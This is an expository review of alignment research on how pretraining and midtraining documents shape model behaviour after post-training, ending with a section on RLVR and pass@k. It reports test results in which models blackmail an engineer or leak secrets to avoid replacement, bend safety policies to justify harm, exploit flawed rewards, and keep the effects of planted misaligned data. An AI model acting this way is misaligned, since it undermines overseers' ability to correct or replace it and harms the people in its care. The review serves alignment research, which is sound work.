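In the base models, adding aligned documents throughout training cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 to 9 percent, a much larger drop than filtering produced. The effect was just as strong on the textbook questions. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on the article questions and by almost nothing on the textbook questions.

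The content of the aligned documents also mattered. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and reliable AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion. Adding these stories during midtraining worked far less well than adding the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that the stories did worse because most of their text is plot and scenery, or that the targeted documents did better mainly because they resembled the test.

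### What remains after SFT and DPO

All the models then received the same post-training on Olmo 3's 2.15 million SFT conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with aligned documents throughout. In log-odds, the gap shrank only from about 2.1 to 1.6.

Post-training changed the behavior little. With only "You are an AI assistant" as the instruction, which is closer to the prompt for the base models, the unfiltered model scored 41 percent and the aligned one 12 percent, slightly worse than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the small effect of post-training to the fact that their pretraining documents concern deception and the pursuit of power, while the safety examples in Olmo 3's post-training data mostly concern toxic language and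 requests for dangerous information. The experiment therefore shows that an alignment prior can persist through later training on other behavior. It didn't test how well the prior would withstand training on the same behavior.

The aligned documents may have made the model somewhat less capable. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49 percent for the unfiltered model, 45 percent with aligned documents throughout and 47 percent with aligned documents in midtraining only. Part of the drop looks like ordinary variation between training runs. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, accuracy fell from 66 to 55 percent when the researchers added the documents to unfiltered data, but stayed at 66 percent with filtered data. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, however, the filtered version did worse.

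### When unwanted text helps later training

In the table, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining surprisingly did better than the unfiltered one, scoring 21 percent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to target. But the model scored 42 percent when the misaligned documents appeared only in midtraining, and 43 percent when it was trained on them in a short extra stage after midtraining. The effects of planted pretraining data can therefore persist through later alignment training.

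Post-training lowered the rate by 25 to 31 points in the three models with misaligned documents, compared with 11 points in the unfiltered model. The two models with late documents still ended up worse than the one with misaligned documents throughout because they started from 67 and 74 percent, while it started from 51. Its lower starting point remains unexplained. The model became more aligned early in midtraining, although its data still contained the same proportion of misaligned documents, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

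Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar pattern with toxic language. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan posts in the data ranged from 0 to 25 percent. They trained two models on each mixture and used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100.

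| Treatment | No 4chan posts | 10 percent 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text, without changing its weights. Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this.

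With 10 percent toxic posts, the base model was more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model. After DPO, toxicity was lowest at 15 percent toxic posts and rose again at 20 percent. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum instead predicts that the same rewards would leave the more toxic base model more toxic. Li and colleagues propose that a network trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity with directions it also uses for other concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too, and that more examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 25 percent 4chan posts than from that of the clean model.

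A base model's behavior can therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave after post-training. In the terms of the moon-prompt tables, the pretraining data and the tuning interact strongly. The size of the effect is less certain, because the models are very small and had little training, and those whose data included toxic posts also trained on more text overall.

### Safety text and later fine-tuning

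In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed how harmful material appears in the pretraining data of 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the risks, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text. While the model writes, a search method can then drop drafts that are likely to lead to the tag.

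The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the model produces harmful content, was 44 percent for the ordinary base model and 11 percent for the safety-pretrained one. Instruction tuning that included refusals brought all the models close to zero, so anyone testing them at this point would have seen no effect of pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a math dataset unrelated to safety, and the difference returned. The ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8 percent, compared with about 8 percent for the safety-pretrained model.

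| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0% |

Changing the text roughly halved the rate, and the tags account for the rest of the drop to 8 percent. Adding the tags only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30 percent. The tagged models also saw some tagged examples in instruction tuning, so their post-training differed slightly from that of the other models.

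Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest documents made the model less safe, which they attribute to the model never having seen the patterns it needs to reject. Filtering helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but they removed text about AI, which affects what a model expects an AI to do. Their model would still have learned most of what it knows about harm from the remaining text.

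Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their finished models on about 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed near their post-training levels, with no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four main models gave broadly misaligned answers, and no version of the pretraining data consistently protected against this.

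### Early or late in pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested adding aligned documents only during midtraining, the last 9 percent of base model training. This took about a tenth as many aligned documents as including them throughout training. Models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless still showed 81 percent of the improvement that came from including the documents throughout, while models without that instruction showed only 49 percent. A short extra stage after midtraining, with 500 million tokens of aligned documents, produced nearly 100 percent of the improvement with the instruction and 91 percent without it. Developers could therefore add the documents to an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

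Earlier work suggested the opposite. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, a classifier labels each sentence as good or bad, the model learns to predict the labeled text, and users then prompt it with the "good" label. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same labels was much less effective, even with 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning. These experiments tested plain text generation, since the models were never trained as assistants.

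*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing of the safety text from *Safety Pretraining*. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on only safe documents at first, with the rewritten pages and refusals added after 0, 20 or 60 percent of 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, and a model trained on only safe documents throughout was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 0 or 20 percent was better. The search method that avoids warning tags worked best when the tags were in the data from the start. Starting later also reduced the total amount of safety text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing.

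*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were given the same amount of added text on different schedules. The researchers wrote a set of principles for an assistant and had a language model add short first-person comments based on them to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage. All the models then went through the same SFT, with answers that expressed the same principles.

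In the larger models, which had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, early comments reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 18 points compared with no comments and by 19 points compared with late comments. Late comments therefore did not reduce risky choices, though they did improve resistance to jailbreaks. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantages of early comments were only about 2 and 4 points, so a small experiment could easily have missed the effect.

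The gain also depended on post-training. The advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared when SFT used the original answers to the same prompts, without the principles, but changing the share of safety prompts in the SFT data from 0 to 60 percent had little effect on the advantage. Minder and colleagues conclude that SFT must connect the assistant to the character that the model learned in pretraining.

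The two studies may disagree about timing because of their tests. Tice and colleagues' late documents describe what an AI does in situations like those in the test questions, so the model can apply them directly. Minder and colleagues' comments concern ordinary web pages, and a model may need much more practice to apply their principles to unfamiliar dilemmas. Neither group repeated its training runs with other random seeds.

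Early comments did not protect refusals in the way that *Safety Pretraining* might suggest. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent across Minder and colleagues' models, and introducing the comments early had no clear benefit. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented the increase. The models with early comments kept their lead on the moral dilemmas. The pretraining data in *Safety Pretraining* contained actual refusals, which may explain why its models kept refusing after fine-tuning.

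### Would the effect hold in practice?

Tice and colleagues' test closely resembles their training documents. None of the documents were written for the textbook questions, but these questions cover similar themes, and the same model wrote them in the same two-option format. The midtraining data also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Choosing the right letter is much easier than behaving well over a long task with tools, which models of this size can't do reliably. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini and found that the effect faded on more realistic tests.

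The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest. With a similar instruction, the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models chose it on 7.7 and 13.3 percent of the article questions. Those rates are close to the 9.3 percent of the model trained on the synthetic documents, though neither OLMo model had trained on them. Developers can therefore reach similar scores on this test without adding aligned documents. The comparison doesn't show why the OLMo models did better than the unfiltered model, because they differ from it in many ways, including far more pretraining in OLMo 3's case.

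The error ranges that Tice and colleagues report measure variation across prompt wordings, not across training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap between the unfiltered and aligned models after post-training, but the 4.5-point gap between adding documents throughout and adding them only in midtraining could easily be noise. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and they leave to future work whether the effect survives longer post-training aimed at deception and the pursuit of power.

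## Experiments that add alignment documents before post-training

Changing the training data throughout pretraining is expensive, so several research groups start from a finished base model. They continue next-token training on documents about how an AI should behave, then apply the usual post-training. Researchers call this approach alignment midtraining. The documents are prose, such as memos, news articles and stories, rather than conversations between a user and an assistant. A control model skips this step or is trained on unrelated text, then goes through the same post-training.

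Adding alignment documents before post-training addresses a weakness of learning from examples. If every fine-tuning example is a short reply to a child's question, like the moon prompt, the examples fit both a rule to keep answers short and a rule to suit each answer to its reader. These rules lead to different answers when a doctor asks about drug interactions, and the examples don't favor either rule. Documents that explain why the replies are short might lead the model to learn one rule rather than the other. Since SFT has no KL penalty, the documents can affect its result only through the initial weights.

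### Identical fine-tuning with different documents

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026), a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this idea with two model specs, which are documents that set out how a model should behave. Both specs contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on synthetic documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats expressing the cheese preferences.

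The copies generalized differently. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, which the chats had not covered. The one trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly. The results are averages over four training seeds.

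An independent reproduction was less consistent. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and asked whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese chats, or simply made it favor affordable or American things directly. They separated these effects by calculating the interaction:

(documents and chats − chats only) − (documents only − neither)

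Each term is a model's score for the value in question. Of the 12 interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest interaction for the America documents, at 0.16, and Mistral Nemo had the largest for the affordability documents, at 0.20, but neither had an interaction for the other set. The reproduction used one run per condition, and its materials differed somewhat from the originals because Li and colleagues had not released all of them.

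Li and colleagues also tested a more serious behavior, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. They wrote a spec that explains why a model should accept being replaced, and trained two models on documents about it. They then ran SFT on single-turn chats in which the model reasons and answers in line with the spec. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

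| Model | Original | SFT only | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents accounted for most of the reduction in Qwen2.5, but SFT alone achieved most of it in Qwen3. The documents had less effect as the SFT data grew from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, and with the most data the rate was close to zero for both versions of Qwen3. The main benefit was that models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same rate.

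The content of the spec also mattered. With a spec of five bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harm in 20 percent of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules cut this to 2 percent, while lengthening the spec by the same amount with more detailed rules cut it to 12 percent.

Both models in these Qwen experiments had already gone through post-training before they were trained on the documents, whereas the cheese experiment started from a base model.

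### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic has used similar documents to train its own models. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in post-training, because nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tools. They propose that in an unfamiliar situation, such as acting as an agent with access to email, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

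The base model may have the most influence on situations that post-training doesn't cover. The researchers tried to change the model's behavior in those situations by training base models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's model spec, and on stories about AIs that behave according to it. They then did a small amount of general SFT. The largest mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of them described an AI coping calmly with a difficult conversation.

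Better SFT data also filled the gap. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests, including one for blackmail, fell from 22 to about 1 percent. This improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the rate fell only to 19 percent. Training on examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the model declined to misbehave, lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

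To test whether the documents' effect would last through reinforcement learning, the researchers prepared four checkpoints of a smaller model. One had only general SFT, and another was trained on the constitution documents before the same SFT, so these two differed only in the documents. The other two combined the documents with more targeted SFT. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that the checkpoints that were more aligned at the start stayed more aligned throughout.

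This reinforcement learning rewarded the same sort of conduct that the documents described. It didn't erase the advantage, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the rewards favored something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in tasks that encourage it.

### OpenAI's runs without safety training

OpenAI found much less benefit in March 2026, using documents that Tice and colleagues had written for their pretraining experiments. Its researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, after ordinary pretraining, and prepared three versions:

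- One trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI makes the right choice, about 340 million tokens.
- One trained on the same number of documents in which an AI makes a harmful choice.
- One skipped this stage.

All three versions then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

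On the multiple-choice questions that accompany the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and even smaller on the textbook questions, which are less like the documents.

The order did not hold on seven chat tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations where models tend to deceive the user and a version of the blackmail scenario. The model trained on good examples of AI behavior and the one trained on bad examples scored similarly on five of the seven. The good examples gave better results on blackmail, and the bad ones on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On every test, both models did at least as well as the one trained without the documents. The researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment may help by making the topic more prominent, however the AIs in them behave.

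The average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Further reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to safety changed both chat and agentic scores more than the choice of documents did.

OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that other kinds of documents might work better. The lack of safety training may also matter. In both the work on model specs and Minder and colleagues' experiments, documents had their full effect only when SFT then demonstrated the behavior they described, and OpenAI's post-training included no such demonstrations.

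### The shipping-dispatch experiment

In September 2026, Baines and colleagues studied directly how later training interacts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The dispatcher can follow either of two motives:

- Under the profit motive, it picks the crew with the lowest total price.
- Under the charter motive, it applies a set of rules that never mention price. A crew must have enough skill, fewer than three runs that week and any specialty the job requires. Among the crews that qualify, the job goes to the one with the fewest runs that year, and further rules settle ties.

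The main experiments used the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. The charter and profit sets each had 47.5 million distinct tokens, repeated four times for a total of 190 million, and the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text. Every copy then had the same general instruction tuning.

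Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 dispatch problems whose answers name only the chosen crew. In the ambiguous version of this data, the charter and the profit motive always lead to the same choice, so the examples don't show which one the dispatcher is following. Other versions replace 164 of the examples (2 percent) with problems where the two lead to different choices. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew on new problems of this second kind.

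| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favor profit | 2% favor the charter | 100% favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% | 98% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% | 98% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% | 92% |

The documents almost completely determine the model's motive when the examples are ambiguous. But 164 examples that favor profit make the charter model follow the charter 13 percent of the time instead of 90. The results show a reversal only for the charter model, although Baines and colleagues write that 2 percent is enough to reverse the preference in either direction. After 164 examples that favor the charter, the profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than it followed the charter (46 to 38 percent).

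The conflicting data are stronger evidence than their 2 percent share suggests. The other 98 percent of the examples fit both motives, so only these 164 distinguish between them, and all 164 point the same way. These examples moved charter-following in the control model, which had read nothing about dispatchers, from 37 percent down to 5 or up to 77.

The documents still had some effect after the conflicting examples. The gap between the charter model and the control, measured in log-odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest one, shrank from about 3.0 to 1.1. The remaining gap is only 8 percentage points, and it did not appear in every model. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 followed the charter 75 percent of the time with ambiguous examples but 5 percent after the conflicting ones, compared with 10 percent for its control. Greatly increasing midtraining, to a billion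 tokens of charter documents, raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate only from 13 to 17 percent.

The paper gives three different token counts for the conflicting examples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000. It consistently gives the number of examples as 164. At 300 to 1,200 tokens each, they total between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, so 45,000 is slightly too low and either of the other two counts is possible. The model learned only from the answers, which make up about 2 percent of the text, so it overrode the charter documents after training on at most about 4,000 tokens per pass through the data.

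Asking the charter model about its values would not have revealed the change in its decisions. With or without the conflicting examples in its fine-tuning, it scored about the same on a quiz about the charter and was about as likely to recite the rules and to say it would put rules before profit. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive, but after the conflicting examples it chose that crew less often as the price rose.

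### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

Alignment midtraining would be most useful for situations that developers can't cover with examples. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven crew-selection rules out of the fine-tuning problems: the limit of three runs per week and the tie-break based on how often a crew had deferred. The charter documents explained all seven rules, and every fine-tuning example now followed the charter.

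On problems decided by the five demonstrated rules, the charter and control models both followed the charter nearly every time, so the documents made no difference. On problems decided by the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised charter-following from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the larger Gemma 3 model.

The increase in GLM-4.5-Air is substantial, though the model still broke the rules nearly half the time. The increase in Gemma may be partly due to chance. Each figure comes from one training run, and in the main experiment, four Gemma controls that differed only in the amount of unrelated text scored from 26 to 43 percent.

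Part of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific assignment, while the rest only described the rules and their purpose. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two rules with descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. A separate test with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model removed the worked examples for all the rules and used ambiguous fine-tuning. Charter-following was 65 percent with the usual documents, 37 percent with descriptions only and 22 percent in the control.

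In another setting, fine-tuning made models less likely to use rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The researchers wrote documents about an imaginary programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and logical operators such as AND are in capitals. They fine-tuned models on about 1,000 examples, most of which were programs that used four of the new rules and none of another four. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 percent, while use of the others fell from 75 to 50 percent. Use of the others fell even more in the smaller models. The models may have learned from the example programs to write code without those rules.

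### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

Baines and colleagues also replaced the final fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous dispatch problems. This required a model that could already reason well, so they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to Google's finished chat model.

After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 40 percent of the time and the control 20 percent. (The gap is 34 points in the text, which doesn't match the full results.) After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason first, the documents gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The comparison is not exact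 because the control was trained on only 50 million tokens of unrelated text, while the other model was trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents.

The model's reasoning shows that it remembered at least some of the documents' content. It often used the charter's rules to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers can't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. If it had forgotten some, comparing prices would have earned the reward more reliably than applying the rules it still remembered.

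Reinforcement learning therefore had different effects depending on what it rewarded. Anthropic's rewards favored the conduct described in the documents, and the advantage lasted. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to unrelated problems, and the documents' effect had largely faded on tests unlike the documents. In the dispatch task, both motives earned the same reward, and most of the documents' influence disappeared when the model answered without reasoning.

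### When later data leave the behavior undecided

Whether the documents helped seems to depend on what the later training data could teach by themselves. The cheese chats and the ambiguous dispatch problems each fit two explanations, and the documents made the models more likely to adopt one of them. The documents added little when the later data supported only one explanation. For example, all the dispatch models followed the charter at least 92 percent of the time when every training example demonstrated it.

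The same account explains why conflicting examples do less damage in some experiments. Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-32B on the agentic misalignment data from the model spec study, with some of the answers reversed to break the spec.

| Share of reversed answers | SFT only | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 20% | Higher than with documents | 67% |

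With 2 percent of the answers reversed, the documents still cut the rate of harmful actions by about half. The other 98 percent of the answers in this dataset supported the spec, whereas in the dispatch task they were neutral. With 20 percent reversed, the model was as misaligned as the original Qwen2.5. Qwen3 reached its original rate only when 80 percent of the answers broke the spec.

Documents can also limit what a model learns from partly bad fine-tuning data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model. In their documents, the token signals a quarantine mode in which AIs may misbehave for research purposes, and AIs behave normally outside this mode. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every system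 prompt, and tested it without the token.

Adding the documents lowered the rate of risky advice from 49 to 21 percent and broader misalignment from 41 to 17 percent, compared with a model that had the same prompts but no documents. The model still picked up harmless features of the data, such as answering in German. The risky examples could have taught the model to give bad advice either in general or only in quarantine mode, and the documents made the second outcome more likely.

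O'Brien and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which worked at least as well. They fine-tuned another model with a system prompt describing it as an assistant that gives dangerous advice, then removed the prompt for testing. This model gave less risky advice than those trained on the documents and had a similar rate of broader misalignment. The benefit of the documents also did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the bad behavior.

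The documents do not always have a lasting effect, even on an undecided behavior. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The first model trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the document format may not explain the difference.

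The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning, although these had nothing to do with animals. Tice and colleagues' models kept most of their advantage through much longer post-training, but they had been trained on at least about 100 times as many document tokens, and their test closely resembled those documents. No experiment has yet varied the amount of text and its similarity to the test separately, so it is unclear which made the effect last.

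## Reinforcement learning started from different base models

The base model's contribution is easier to measure for ability than for conduct, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks that can be checked this way. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes the base model's existing abilities more reliable.

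### What pass@k measures

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first in 60 percent and the second in 0.1 percent.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 34% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 30% | 50% | 56% |

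The trained model is six times as accurate as the base model when each gets one attempt. With 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model usually solves only one.

If a base model solves a problem within k attempts, it could already produce the solution, and training only had to make that solution more frequent. If the base model fails in thousands of attempts and the trained model succeeds, training probably added something. The test only makes sense when k is small enough to sample in practice, because a model that gives every token some probability would eventually write any answer.

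A single set of k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers sample a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate for each problem

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, and pass@2 is 50 percent.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons for code and visual problems. The trained models did better when both were given one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts.

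| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Another Qwen2.5-7B pair was tested on AIME 2024, a 30-problem high school competition. The base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

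The losses at large k are much smaller than the gains at k = 1. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and the base model scored 69.1. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning made few additional problems solvable than that it made many unsolvable.

If the KL penalty has a beta of 0.001 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimum multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by exp(1,000). A model at that optimum would solve every training problem that the base model has any realistic chance of solving. The drop on the training problems must therefore come from the training process rather than the objective. In a separate test by Yue and colleagues, adding a KL penalty of that size left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

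A model can instead gain new abilities through SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The ceiling they describe applies to reinforcement learning as researchers then practiced it, not to all training after pretraining.

### Longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) responded that earlier runs may have been too short and covered too few kinds of tasks. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on varied tasks, periodically resetting the reference policy, and reported that the model could solve new kinds of problems. They started from an SFT checkpoint trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, so "base" in this exchange does not mean a model that has only been pretrained.

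Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested the ProRL checkpoints with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The group includes four of ProRL's eight authors. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Sampling the same model twice would also produce gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers, so chance alone doesn't explain the imbalance.

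Only nine of the 48 gains were in mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL version kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts. More often, training made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve given enough attempts. On a hard graph-coloring task, accuracy with one attempt rose from 12 to 96 percent, but both models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts.

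Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with reinforcement learning and once with SFT. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the reinforcement learning model solved 40.8 percent with one attempt and the SFT model solved 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2 percent and the reinforcement learning model 55.2 percent. The narrowing therefore depends on the training method as well as on the base model and the data.

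### Objections to pass@k

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64 percent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts, so a high score at large k can come from guessing alone. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. With a threshold of 10 percent, the base model in the two-problem example would score 0 percent and the trained model 50 percent.

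Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, instead count an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. They argue that rewarding correct answers indirectly improves reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, it earns an above-average reward, and training makes it more common. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer is still rewarded, so the argument fails when a base model has a reliable shortcut.

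With ordinary pass@k, the Qwen2.5-32B base model caught up with its trained version, as in Yue and colleagues' results. When an 8-billion-parameter model also checked the reasoning, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. It differed little from the base model on two easier tests and was no better on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time, and for five of six AIME 2024 problems. Guessing also can't explain their results on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests. But they checked few problems by hand and the automatic judge makes mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the base models' success on hard mathematics is luck.

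### The dispute in 2026

Much of the 2026 work examines when reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. One factor is the stage of training at which it starts. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model the solutions, which left less to discover. A k of 32 is low for testing whether a model can solve new problems, since in other studies trained models often still outperform their base models at that k.

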